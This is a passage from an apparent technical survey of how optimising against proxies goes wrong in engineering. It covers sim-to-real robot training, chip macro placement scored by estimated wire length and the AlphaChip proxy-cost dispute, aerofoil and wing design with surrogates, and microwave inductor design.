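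In those tests, a motor had to swing up a pendulum and balance it, and a robot arm had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. For each method, the researchers trained 20 policies and ran each one five times, making 400 runs on the pendulum and 300 with the cup, where SimOpt did not apply. Policies trained without randomisation did very well in the nominal simulator but failed on the real machines. On the pendulum, the median policy from each of BayRn, SimOpt and fixed randomisation passed the threshold for success, but results varied much more with fixed randomisation. BayRn also did better than fixed randomisation at the cup task.

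This experiment trained 20 policies per method, so it is better evidence for randomisation than the earlier one. Its evidence for BayRn is weaker, because the fixed distributions were drawn at random from the allowed ranges, and an engineer might have chosen better ones. BayRn's final averages for the pendulum's masses and lengths were within about 5% of the nominal values, yet policies trained on exactly the nominal values failed.

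Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, tested a similar search using a second simulator in place of reality. Compared with default settings, the optimised randomisation distributions improved the performance of a simulated hopping robot by 102% on average and of a walking one by 80%.

BayRn only partly solves the problem of effects missing from the simulator. A low return on the robot shows that something is wrong even if no simulator models the cause, but BayRn can only adjust parameters the simulator already has. Extra friction might approximate the effect of a worn gear, but no choice of mass or friction will close a hole in a simulated wall. Trials on a single robot may also tune the result to that robot, as with Thompson's evolved circuit.

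### The cost of wide randomisation

Varying every simulator parameter over a wide range during training makes a policy cautious, even on a robot that matches the nominal simulator, because the policy learns to favour actions that are safe under all the conditions. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes this drawback and recommends measuring the most important quantities first and randomising only what remains uncertain.

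*GzDRL* (2026), a simulation study, trained policies to balance a pendulum on a drone, with and without varying mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10%. The policy trained with these variations scored 7% lower during training, but 46% higher over 1,000 simulated runs with varied parameters.

Narrow ranges can reduce performance too. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a walking robot. The typical error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.20 metres per second with the chosen ranges, 0.27 with wider ones and 0.35 with narrower ones.

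Xu and Tran found a similar pattern on their cart-pole when they trained a second policy to swing the hanging pendulum up. Their first version was trained in one exact simulator and succeeded there. On the real machine, it switched the motor from −6.5 to +9.1 volts in 0.02 seconds. The cart slipped, a plastic wheel broke, and they had to stop the run after about two seconds. They note that such rapid switching is in some sense closer to the mathematical optimum. The policy did not learn to avoid it because the simulator left out wear and slipping.

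They then smoothed the motor commands with a filter and tried several kinds of randomisation. In the randomised cases below, the ranges widened gradually during training.

| Parameters varied | Range | Successful swing-ups in simulation, no disturbance | Successful swing-ups in simulation, severe disturbance | Worked on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (two policies) | – | 100 of 100 | 82 and 83 of 100 | No |
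| Three properties of the motor | ±5% | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | Yes |
| The same three and the friction of the hinge | ±10% | 100 of 100 | 88 of 100 | No |
| All physical parameters | ±10% | 100 of 100 | 88 of 100 | No |

Without disturbance, the simulator couldn't distinguish the policy that worked from those that failed, but under severe disturbance it ranked the working policy first. The range, the number of parameters and the speed of widening all changed between cases, so the study can't show which mattered. Xu and Tran treat the result as limited evidence.

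The reward formula was also a poor guide to whether a policy could do the task. One policy, trained with four randomised parameters but without the gradual widening, never got the pendulum near upright in 100 undisturbed simulated runs. Its average reward was still higher, at −915, than the −1,329 of the policy in the third row, which succeeded every time.

### Recent measurements on physical robots

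*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) used a much more demanding machine, a bicycle robot driven on an outdoor trail, to repeat the comparison between policies trained with and without randomisation. In one simulated setting, a policy trained without randomisation survived 95% of its runs, compared with 91% and 94% for two randomised policies, but it was tested in an easier simulator with the random variation turned off. The physical robot vibrated strongly and fell at once when it ran policies trained without randomisation.

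*SO-101 Bench* (2026) measured the remaining gap between simulation and reality more systematically, using a small robot arm that moves objects around a table. The researchers tested five policies trained without real data from their set-up, including several that learned from simulated demonstrations rather than through reinforcement learning. They ran each policy on the same 45 arrangements of objects, once in a detailed simulation and once on the physical arm.

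All five policies succeeded more often in simulation than on the physical arm. But their ranking was the same in both, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times, so picking the winner in simulation also picked the policy that did best in the real trials. That policy succeeded in 29 of the 45 real trials, or 64%, and one of its competitors succeeded in 24. In simulation, the best policy solved 10 arrangements that this competitor failed, and the competitor solved 2 that the best policy failed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. On the physical arm the counts were 10 and 5, which could easily be due to chance. Five of the best policy's 16 real failures happened because the arm knocked a bin that was lighter than the simulated one.

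Most projects don't measure the gap this carefully. *AGILE* (2026), a training workflow for humanoid robots, transferred policies for five tasks to real hardware but judged their success there by watching the robots. It measured command-following accuracy only in a second simulator. During development, most failures came from errors in modelling the motors and contact with surfaces, or from policies that demanded movements too aggressive for real motors.

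Successful transfer can also depend on more real data than reports of it suggest. According to *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), engineers usually measure the robot, train a policy in simulation, install it without further training, and use the results to improve the simulator. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a policy can be called "zero-shot", meaning it was not trained on the robot itself, even if engineers used real data to set the simulator's parameters or to choose which version of the policy to install.

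Choosing which version of a policy to use on the robot is itself a search. Training saves many versions, and once the returns level off, their scores fluctuate without clearly improving. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, observe that practitioners usually try several high-scoring versions on the robot and keep one that works, because the highest simulated score is not a reliable guide. They propose recalculating each version's score with extra weight, up to a fixed limit, on the simulated situations where it does worst. They report that this score predicted real performance better than the ordinary one in tests that included walking robots in a laboratory.

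Simulation can also reduce the number of real trials needed to evaluate a finished policy. *Physical AI* describes a way to combine simulated scores with hardware trials to get a valid confidence interval for real performance. For an interval of similar width, this method needs 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials than testing on the robot alone.

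## Chip layouts optimised for estimated wire length

After chip designers decide where the largest blocks of a chip go, they must complete several more design stages before a computer can calculate how fast the chip would run. Programs that search for good block positions therefore score each layout with a quick estimate, usually of how much wire it will need.

### Macro placement and half-perimeter wire length

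Engineers call the large blocks macros, and many of them are memories. The rest of the logic is made up of standard cells, tiny circuits that each perform a simple operation. The processor core ariane133, a common test circuit, has 132 macros and about 170,000 standard cells. Macro placement decides where the macros go. Other programs then fit the standard cells into the remaining space, lay out the network that distributes the clock signal and route the wires. They also insert buffers, small amplifiers that speed up signals on long wires. This sequence is the design flow.

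The final measures of timing, power and area come from the finished layout. Timing is measured by slack, the time available for a signal to arrive minus the time it takes. If three paths have slacks of −0.3, −0.1 and +0.2 nanoseconds, the worst negative slack is −0.3 nanoseconds. The total negative slack, which adds up only the negative values, is −0.4 nanoseconds.

The usual estimate of wire length works on nets, which are groups of pins that the wires must connect. For each net, the program finds the smallest upright rectangle that contains the pins, and adds its width and height:

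HPWL = sum over all nets of (max x − min x) + (max y − min y).

Half-perimeter wire length estimates the wire a net needs as the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle containing its pins. A macro-only version leaves out the pins on standard cells, so a program can compute it before placing those cells. Suppose a net joins macro pins at (0, 0) and (3, 1) to a standard cell at (2, 5). The full version gives 3 + 5 = 8 and the macro-only version gives 3 + 1 = 4. Moving the two macros closer together lowers the macro-only figure even if they block space the cells need.

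### Six placement programs in one design flow

In *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024), Wang, Geng and colleagues tested whether layouts with low estimated wire length lead to good chips. Their benchmark, ChiPBench, contains 20 circuits, from a camera interface with 332 cells to a small processor with about 860,000. They ran six placement programs and sent every layout through the same open-source flow, OpenROAD, which also has its own default macro placer. The results for macro placement come from only the eight circuits that contain macros.

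The table shows each program's result divided by the default placer's. Lower is better in every column, and "slack" means the size of the total negative slack.

| Program | ariane133: macro-only length | ariane133: routed length | ariane133: slack | Eight circuits: macro-only length | Eight circuits: routed length | Eight circuits: slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDMP | 0.31 | 0.83 | 3.21 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
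| DREAMPlace | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.16 | 0.86 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| WireMask-EA | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.47 | 0.96 | 1.44 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 1.36 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.31 |
| MaskPlace | 1.65 | 1.15 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 1.15 | 0.98 |

On ariane133, AutoDMP cut the macro-only wire length to 31% of the default placer's, but its total negative slack was 3.2 times as bad. MaskPlace had the longest macro-only length and the best timing. A designer who chose among the seven layouts by macro-only length would have picked AutoDMP's, whose total negative slack was 7.8 times that of MaskPlace's. This is a large regret in timing. There was no regret in power or area, because AutoDMP's layout was also the best of the seven on both. (Inflation has no meaning here, since wire length and slack don't share a scale.)

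Wang and colleagues give two causes. First, AutoDMP's layout received fewer buffers when the flow repaired its timing, which saves area and power but leaves long connections slow. Second, the slowest paths limit a chip's speed, and a program can shorten total wire length without shortening those paths. Even on a single path, length doesn't reliably predict delay. The worst path in ChiPFormer's layout was a third longer than AutoDMP's, yet a signal crossed it about 9% faster. Both explanations fit the figures, but Wang and colleagues did not test the first by adding buffers to AutoDMP's layout.

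The same pattern is weaker when averaged over the eight circuits. AutoDMP's slack was 54% worse than the default's on average, or 30% worse excluding ariane133. It was worse on six circuits and better on two. MaskPlace's advantage almost disappears, since it beat the default placer on four circuits and lost on the other four. MaskPlace is also designed to keep wires short but did so badly on these circuits, so its long wires were not a deliberate trade for speed.

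Results for a single circuit can also vary widely by chance. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) ran a different placer nine times on another version of the Ariane processor. The total negative slack ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, nearly a sixfold difference. Wang and colleagues report only one result per program and circuit, so the factor of 3.2 on ariane133 could be partly due to chance. Their comparison may also favour the default placer, because several of the other programs can't enforce a minimum spacing between macros, which sometimes caused errors later in the flow.

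### Which estimates predict routed length

Five of the six programs reduced the macro-only length on average, but only AutoDMP reduced the length of the routed wires. Wang and colleagues found that routed length correlates weakly with macro-only length and very strongly with full half-perimeter length. Macro-only length is therefore a poor estimate even of wire length.

Neither version tracked timing, and routed length was only weakly correlated with slack. Wang and colleagues found the same problem when they kept the macros fixed and compared programs for placing standard cells. On average, DREAMPlace's full half-perimeter length was 2% shorter than the default program's, but its total negative slack was 4.7 times as large. The 4.7 figure overstates the typical increase because it includes one circuit on which the negative slack was 22 times as large.

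Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the estimates more closely in *EGGPlacer*, using four variants of one method. EGGPlacer starts with macros in random positions and moves them step by step towards a plausible layout. Each step can include two optional corrections. One places the standard cells roughly around the macros and reduces the full wire length, and the other uses a learned model to reduce the predicted temperature. The four variants use both corrections, either one, or neither.

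Zhou and colleagues ran every variant on 20 ChiPBench circuits and ranked each circuit's four layouts twice, once by estimated wire length and once by routed wire length. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Estimate | Average rank correlation with routed length | Circuits on which it picked the variant with the shortest routed wires |
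|---|---|---|
| Macro-only length | −0.42 | not reported |
| Full length, after DREAMPlace placed the cells | 0.52 | 8 of 20 |
| Full length, after OpenROAD placed the cells | 0.88 | 18 of 20 |

The DREAMPlace estimate is only a little better than chance at finding the winning variant, since a random choice would be right on 5 circuits out of 20. The OpenROAD estimate does much better, probably because the same flow then routes the wires. The two programs use closely related mathematics, yet they often ranked the same macro layouts differently.

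The negative correlation comes mainly from the wire-length correction. With that correction alone, macro-only length rose by 42% on average but routed length fell by 6%, presumably because the macros left better space for the cells. A designer who ranked these variants by macro-only length would tend to reject the better ones. Zhou and colleagues warn that the result applies to four variants of their own method and doesn't mean that longer macro-only wires improve a layout.

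### The proxy cost of Google's placer

A dispute over Google's chip placer, now called AlphaChip, is partly about how much a weak proxy matters. In June 2021 its developers wrote in *Nature* that in under six hours it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics", including power, performance and area.

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning. It places the macros one at a time on a grid, after which another program arranges the standard cells in clusters and computes a proxy cost:

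cost = wire length + ½ · density + ½ · congestion.

Density measures how crowded the cells are, and congestion measures how crowded the wires are likely to be. Each term is normalised. The reward is the negative of the cost, so training pushes the cost down without calculating slack or power.

In 2023, Cheng and colleagues reported that this cost correlated only poorly with the final measures. They repeated the work with more computing power, newer chip technology and the trained model that Google had released, and published the results in late 2025. The table gives Kendall rank correlations from both studies. If the correlation is τ, the layout with the lower cost is also the better one in a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of layouts.

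| Final measure | 2023 test, 45-nanometre technology | Later test, 7-nanometre technology |
|---|---|---|
| Routed wire length | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Power | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Worst negative slack | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Total negative slack | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Standard-cell area | −0.01 | 0.06 |

Of two layouts in the later test, the one that scored better on the optimised metric had the shorter routed wires 70% of the time but the better total slack only 55% of the time. The test used 30 layouts, too few to distinguish a correlation below about 0.25 from zero.

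Google replied between the two studies with *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). They objected mainly that the 2023 study had not trained their method properly, because it skipped the pre-training on other chips, used far less computing power and stopped too early. They pointed out that the proxy correlated positively with every final measure except area, which they treat as a fixed limit. They also argued that machine learning often succeeds with weak proxies, such as guessing the next word in language models. Finally, they objected that the 2023 study covered a single circuit in an old technology and left out every layout with a cost above 0.9.

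The objection to the cut-off has some merit, because selecting only high-scoring designs weakens a correlation even when the proxy is useful, as in the earlier example with a thousand candidates. The later test also has a cut-off, at a cost of 1.0. The results only partly support the objection about old technology, because the newer technology improved the correlations with wire length and power but not the one with worst slack.

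Comparisons of finished layouts are better evidence than these correlations, because they show how layouts with a low proxy cost perform. Cheng and colleagues compared layouts from AlphaChip, other programs and human experts on three circuits, each in three technologies. The layout with the lowest proxy cost did not have the best total slack in any of the nine cases. For the BlackParrot processor in 45-nanometre technology, the ranking by proxy cost was almost the reverse of the ranking by slack. The layout with the lowest proxy cost, 0.88, had a total negative slack of 3,013 nanoseconds, while the human expert's layout had the highest proxy cost, 1.26, and a total negative slack of 322 nanoseconds.

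That lowest-cost layout came from simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and occasionally accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Cheng and colleagues used it to minimise the same proxy cost as AlphaChip. It achieved a lower proxy cost than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and shorter routed wires in seven, but AlphaChip had better total slack in six. This pattern is consistent with over-optimisation, but confirming it would require comparing layouts from different stages of a single search.

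Goldie and colleagues also offer evidence on final measures. In a 2020 study at Google, engineers ranked layouts of 20 blocks from the company's AI processors without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Google has since used AlphaChip's layouts in three further generations of those processors, for 10, 15 and then 25 blocks. *Nature* investigated complaints about the original paper and published an addendum in September 2024, which Goldie and colleagues describe as upholding their work.

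Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Goldie and her co-authors developed AlphaChip and Kahng helped develop RePlAce, a placer that the *Nature* paper claimed to beat. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no independent published reproduction of the *Nature* claims. They still found simulated annealing and human experts superior to AlphaChip overall, and said that relying on its proxy cost was unsound. The two sides now agree that this cost is a weak predictor of the final measures. Whether AlphaChip gives good layouts anyway may depend on the chip, and Google's evidence comes from proprietary blocks that outsiders can't test.

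### Better estimates, timing and full runs of the flow

The easiest improvement is to replace macro-only wire length with full wire length. This requires placing the standard cells for each candidate layout, which took DREAMPlace less than 20 seconds on average in Zhou and colleagues' tests. An estimate from the design flow that will be used to finish the chip is better still. But both changes only improve the prediction of routed length. In ChiPBench, AutoDMP had the shortest routed wires on average and the worst timing, so a designer who wanted speed would have chosen the wrong program even with a perfect prediction of routed length.

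Including timing in the objective directly addresses what estimated wire length leaves out. Wang and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to wires on the slowest paths, placing macros and cells together, or training a model to predict the final measures, but they tested none of these as a remedy. Zhou and colleagues leave timing to future work. The *Nature* paper describes one way to reflect timing, by considering how many registers (the circuits that hold a signal until the next clock tick) lie between two blocks. According to Cheng and colleagues, the code Google released uses only direct connections.

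A learned timing predictor would also give the search a new proxy to exploit. EGGPlacer's temperature model shows how this can happen. When Zhou and colleagues added the temperature correction to the wire-length correction, the model predicted that the hottest point would cool by 1.02 °C on average. HotSpot, a slower thermal simulator, calculated 0.28 °C, just over a quarter of the predicted gain. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the two corrections together produced layouts unlike those in the model's training data, and they suggest retraining it on such layouts or limiting how far the search can move.

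A search scores candidates with estimates because it tries far too many to run the full flow on each one. On the Ariane processor, Cheng and colleagues' simulated annealing makes almost 4 billion moves. Even at one minute per layout, running the flow after each move would take one computer about 7,000 years.

Running the full flow on a few finished layouts is practical, and the gain can be large. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the annealing with ten random seeds, the layout with the lowest proxy cost had a total negative slack of 96 nanoseconds, about the average for the ten. The best layout had 37 nanoseconds, and finding it required running the full flow. Among the nine layouts from AlphaChip, however, the one with the lowest proxy cost also had the best timing, so the extra runs would not have changed which layout was chosen.

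All these comparisons rely on results from design tools, not measurements of manufactured chips. OpenROAD and the commercial tools that Cheng and colleagues used calculate slack and power from models of the cells and wires. The stage of measurement also matters. The final measures in the *Nature* paper were taken before detailed routing, while Cheng and colleagues took theirs afterwards. Google has manufactured chips that contain AlphaChip layouts, but neither side has published measurements from two finished chips that differ only in macro placement.

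## Wings and microwave components designed with fast approximate models

An accurate flow simulator can still lead a search to a bad wing if it scores every candidate at a single flight condition. Aerodynamicists encountered this long before they used neural networks. Many now search with surrogates, which predict a simulator's results in about a second or less. Surrogates add their own errors when a search moves away from the designs in their training data. Designers of microwave components have reported the same errors.

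### An aerofoil optimised for one flight condition

In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) started from an aerofoil (the cross-section of a wing) that he had designed by hand in 1987 for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. Such an aircraft mainly needs low drag at the lift it flies with, so Drela's program minimised the drag coefficient at a lift coefficient of 1.25. These coefficients express drag and lift without the effects of the wing's size and speed.

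The program changed the shape by adding waves to the surface. At a distance s along a side of total length S, it moved the surface outwards by

Δn = G₁ sin(πs/S) + (1/2) G₂ sin(2πs/S) + … + (1/K) G_K sin(Kπs/S),

and the search chose the amplitudes G. A larger K lets the search shape finer details.

When Drela fixed only the lift, the search produced a very thin aerofoil that nobody could build. He then also fixed the thickness at two points, the angles of the leading and trailing edges, and the wing's tendency to pitch. With 40 free parameters, the drag coefficient fell from 0.00994 to 0.00836, or about 16%. (Drela's text gives 13%, which doesn't match the coefficients.)

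As Drela raised the number of free parameters from 5 to 40, drag at the chosen lift coefficient kept falling, but the range of lift over which the new aerofoil beat the old one shrank to almost nothing. He judged that the aerofoils were getting considerably worse in practice. This is over-optimisation, where the number of parameters is the optimisation pressure and the same flow solver, run at other lift coefficients, provides the reference evaluation.

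The cause was a small bump that the search had added to the wing to fill a bubble of stagnant air. Such bubbles form at low speeds, when the smooth layer of air next to the wing separates from the surface and reattaches further back, and the mixing where it reattaches adds drag. But the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump and formed a bigger bubble. At higher lift, friction rose quickly and the wing soon stalled.

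The solver had no bug, and Drela says the optimiser gave the correct answer to the problem he set. The score left out every other lift coefficient, as the helmet standards leave out the rim.

He found similar behaviour in an aerofoil for jet aircraft, the RAE 2822, which he optimised at Mach 0.74 (74% of the speed of sound). The drag coefficient fell by 37%, from 0.0178 to 0.0112, because the new shape had no shock wave at that speed. At lower speeds its drag was considerably higher than the original's, and just above Mach 0.74 a strong shock formed. An earlier version had cut drag by 40%, but it kept the required thickness only at the one point where Drela had fixed it and became thinner across the rest of the part that holds the wing's main structure.

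### Optimising over several conditions

The obvious remedy is to score each shape at several conditions and average the results. For the Daedalus aerofoil, Drela first used two:

F = (1/3) × drag at lift 1.0 + (2/3) × drag at lift 1.5.

The search produced a bump for each of the two conditions, and drag rose between those conditions. The result was still worse in practice than Drela's 1987 design. Optimising for six conditions produced six bumps, each less harmful, and drag was slightly lower than the 1987 design's over the lower part of the range. However, the shape would have been difficult to build with the methods used for human-powered aircraft. Drela also optimised the jet aerofoil at four Mach numbers and considered the result an attractive improvement on the original, apart from its hollow underside and rather thin trailing edge.

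Drela concluded that the number of conditions has to grow in proportion to the number of shape parameters. Each condition needs its own flow solution at every step of the search, and the search typically takes several times as many steps as there are parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore roughly quadruples the computation. Engineers can instead use fewer parameters or limit the curvature of the surface, but this may exclude the best designs. Engineers also have to choose the conditions and weights partly by trial and error. Based on limited experience, Drela favoured sampling conditions slightly beyond the range in which the aircraft will fly.

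*Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* describes an early alternative to averaging, in which the program minimised drag at the design Mach number while keeping drag at another Mach number below a set limit. The resulting airfoils had low drag at the design speed with no increase in drag at lower speeds.

### Why an accurate surrogate can fail at the optimum

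Every extra condition adds a flow solution for each candidate, so engineers have good reason to search with a surrogate. They usually test it on designs held out from the training data, but a search goes beyond the collection that both sets came from.

Suppose a design has one parameter, x, and its true performance is 2x − x², which peaks at 1 when x = 1. An engineer fits a straight line to simulated designs with x between 0 and 0.5. The best line is about 1.5x + 0.04, and it explains 99% of the variation among held-out designs from the same range. A search for the highest predicted performance between x = 0 and x = 2 picks x = 2, where the line predicts 3.04 and the true performance is 0. The inflation is 3.04 and the regret is 1. The best design in the training data, x = 0.5, has a true performance of 0.75. A neural network can fit curves, but its training data don't determine its predictions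 outside their range either.

*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) reports a case involving NeuralFoil, a surrogate for the aerofoil simulator XFOIL. NeuralFoil's average error in drag is as low as 0.37% when air flows smoothly along the surface. But when the researchers searched for the highest ratio of lift to drag at one flight condition, the surrogate and XFOIL differed by about 9% on the best design and by up to 18% on some others. The researchers attribute this partly to the ratio, which amplifies errors, and partly to the search reaching the edge of the region where NeuralFoil is reliable. On a task with several flight conditions, the difference was at most 2.67% for the best designs. Scoring several conditions may make a surrogate's errors harder to exploit, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

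In the same benchmark, every optimiser produced cars with very low predicted drag and visibly unrealistic, drooping rears. Automatic checks flagged these designs as likely exploits. The benchmark has no flow simulation for cars, so it is unknown how much the predictions understate the drag.

In *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026), researchers used each of several methods to reshape 20 cars until a surrogate predicted 30% less drag. When they simulated the new shapes, drag fell by only about 17% to 21%. The surrogate predicted only the drag from air pressure, while the simulation also included skin friction, so part of this shortfall isn't an error. If friction made up a fifth of the total and stayed the same, a real 30% cut in pressure drag would be a 24% cut overall.

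A poor surrogate can also lead to a worse design without overestimating that design's performance. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) compared surrogates trained on different sets of shapes and measured their accuracy along the path of each search using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions. The least accurate surrogate, with an R² of 0.33, predicted a lift-to-drag ratio of 6.43 for its final design, and the simulated ratio was 6.62. But its search missed better designs. A surrogate with an R² of 0.80 led to a design with a simulated ratio of 6.94, and one with an R² of about 0.96 led to a better design still.

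One guard is to keep the search where the surrogate is likely to be right. NeuralFoil reports a confidence with each prediction, and *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) requires it to stay high. Without that limit, the search found a design with a predicted cost 17% lower, but the surrogate's confidence in it was close to zero. (Molecule designers also train surrogates to give unfamiliar designs low scores.)

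Another safeguard is to correct the surrogate's prediction instead of restricting the search. In *Reliable and efficient steady CFD from surrogate predictions through Newton–Krylov correction*, Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the predicted flow as the starting point for an accurate solver, which adjusts it until it satisfies the flow equations. They tested this on aerofoils outside the training data, taken from real optimisation runs. The typical violation of the equations fell by a factor of more than ten million, and in a practical optimisation each generation of designs took about a fifteenth of the time needed with ordinary simulation.

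### Wings that the simulator can't score

Simulators can also fail on unusual designs. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests how well search methods handle such failures. The task is to design a wing, described by 38 parameters, for flight just below the speed of sound. Each wing is scored on its lift-to-drag ratio at a required lift, averaged over three Mach numbers. In each run, a method can score up to 4,096 wings with a surrogate and 32 with the simulator, one after another, before it recommends a wing.

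The surrogate, AeroTransformer, takes about a second per wing, while a simulation takes 30.4 core-hours on average, or about two hours on a 16-core machine. According to *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design* (2026), AeroTransformer was first trained on 28,856 flow fields from 4,239 wings in the public dataset *SuperWing* (2025). All of these came from simulations that converged, so the training data included no examples of failure, but the surrogate still returns a number for any wing.

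The simulator must fill the space around the wing with a mesh of small cells before it can calculate the flow. Most of the failures happened at this meshing stage.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Returned a score | 2,620 |
| Mesh generator stopped without producing a mesh | 2,173 |
| Flow calculation ran out of time or stopped with an error | 1,251 |
| Wing failed the mesh quality check | 557 |
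| Other failures | 28 |
| Total | 6,629 |

In all, 4,009 requests, or 60%, returned no score, partly because of the search space. Each parameter could vary by up to 3.5 standard deviations from its SuperWing average, and 93% of the dataset's wings lie within those limits. But few wings in the dataset are extreme in many parameters at once, so a wing picked at random within the limits is about twice as far from the average wing as a typical SuperWing wing is.

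Yang and colleagues had limited success predicting which designs would fail. They trained three standard classifiers on 4,544 SuperWing designs, including ones that had failed, and measured AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random failure as riskier than a random success. Guessing gives 0.5. In cross-validation, which tests each classifier on parts of the dataset held out from its training, the AUC was 0.65 to 0.71. It was only 0.52 to 0.63 when they trained on the central 85% of designs and tested on the most extreme 15%.

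It ranged from 0.41 to 0.75 on 3,840 wings proposed by optimisers, depending on the classifier and the required lift. At the lowest lift, no classifier did noticeably better than guessing. Part of this drop may instead come from a difference in flight conditions, because the classifiers learned to predict failure under SuperWing's conditions and WingBench uses its own.

### Searching with and without feedback from the simulations

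Three of the methods in WingBench use CMA-ES, a search that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards the best ones. They differ in how they use simulation results. The version without feedback finishes its surrogate search, keeps the 64 wings with the best predicted scores and simulates the top 32 in order. The second version uses each result to choose which of its 64 stored wings to simulate next, but it can't propose new ones. The feedback-guided version alternates between surrogate search and simulation, and each result changes the wings it proposes afterwards.

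Yang and colleagues also tested a feedback-guided version of differential evolution, which makes new candidates by combining existing ones, and SMAC3, which uses the simulator alone. The table shows how many of ten runs ended with a valid recommendation, and the average lift-to-drag ratio of those recommendations.

| Method | Low lift | Medium lift | High lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, no feedback | 0 | 4 (33.22) | 5 (32.12) |
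| CMA-ES, feedback only reorders stored wings | 0 | 4 (33.22) | 5 (32.12) |
| CMA-ES, feedback changes proposals | 6 (16.76) | 10 (33.04) | 10 (31.64) |
| Differential evolution, feedback changes proposals | 10 (17.52) | 10 (31.09) | 10 (27.05) |
| SMAC3, no surrogate | 9 (10.56) | 7 (17.00) | 6 (12.82) |

At low lift, the version without feedback simulated 320 wings over ten runs, and none received a score. Reordering the stored wings didn't help, because they shared the same faults. Using feedback to change the proposals raised the share of valid recommendations by an average of 57 percentage points across the three lift levels. In the seven comparisons where both versions gave a valid wing, the average ratio was about 0.35 lower with feedback, but seven are too few to confirm a loss. The version without feedback fails in more than half of its runs, yet a designer who looked only at the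 average quality of valid wings would choose it.

The versions also spread their surrogate calls differently over the run, so this comparison tests whole strategies. SMAC3's results show how much the surrogate helps despite its errors. With only 32 simulations to search 38 parameters, SMAC3 produced valid wings whose lift-to-drag ratio averaged about 40% to 60% of the best method's, depending on the required lift.

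Yang and colleagues also gave the task to AI agents built on the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. After 32 simulations, an agent that could choose its own methods had found wings about as good as those from the strongest optimisers, but the agent and the optimisers started with different information and had different amounts of computing power.

The agents' records show inflation at individual steps. In one run at medium lift, an agent ran CMA-ES on the surrogate. Its first wing had a predicted ratio of 32.76 and a simulated ratio of 32.06. Its second was better, with a predicted ratio of 35.70 and a simulated ratio of 33.15, but the inflation rose from 0.70 to 2.55. The agent then subtracted a penalty for distance from the SuperWing designs, and the next wing reached 33.40. In a run at low lift, the predicted ratio rose from 18.30 to 19.08 between two successive wings, while the simulated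 ratio fell from 16.04 to 15.74. In another run, however, the surrogate stayed within 0.5% of the simulator on three successive wings, while a predictor that the agent had built was about 12% too high.

Yang and colleagues stress that a failed simulation does not prove a wing infeasible. They ran the original SuperWing mesh program on 1,913 wings that had failed at the mesh stage, and it failed again on all but one. It produced acceptable meshes for 604 more when they used 129 layers of cells around the wing instead of 81. Nobody has yet calculated the flow around those wings, so their quality is unknown. Time limits caused 31% of the failures in the optimiser study, and a faster computer might have finished some of those simulations. Feedback therefore steers a search away from wings that this simulator handles badly, some of which may be good.

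### Inductors and the "optimization illusion"

Microwave engineers face a similar choice between a slow simulator and a fast surrogate. In *HFORD*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) design inductors and transformers for chips that work at very high radio frequencies. These components are flat metal coils a fraction of a millimetre across, and engineers need an electromagnetic simulation to predict their behaviour.

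Song and colleagues use the term "optimization illusion" for inflation, where a search ends with a nearly perfect score on the surrogate and a poor one in the simulator, even though the surrogate did well on held-out designs. They expect it mostly near the limits of achievable performance, where training examples are scarce. Their surrogate generates a whole curve of performance against frequency, which can look smooth and plausible even when no real coil could produce it. In their illustration, the predicted and simulated curves have similar shapes, but the simulated peak is shifted far enough to miss the target.

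They use three guards:

- Half of the training data comes from a procedure that repeatedly picks a coil whose predicted performance is as far as possible from any already in the dataset, then simulates it. This adds examples near the limits.
- The search lowers the score of a design if a second model has little confidence in the coil dimensions it would need, or if they exceed the allowed ranges.
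- An electromagnetic simulation checks the final design, and the search restarts or refines the design if it fails.

For an inductor at 50 GHz, HFORD reached a quality factor (a measure of how little energy the coil loses) of 27.5 in about two minutes, not counting the time to simulate the 5,000 training examples. A genetic algorithm reached 24.9 in 29 hours, and the best competing method reached 27.7 in 49 minutes. Song and colleagues say their method eliminates the illusion, but they didn't measure how large it was or run the search without the guards. They also checked the results only in simulation.

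### Using a physical law to find a surrogate's errors

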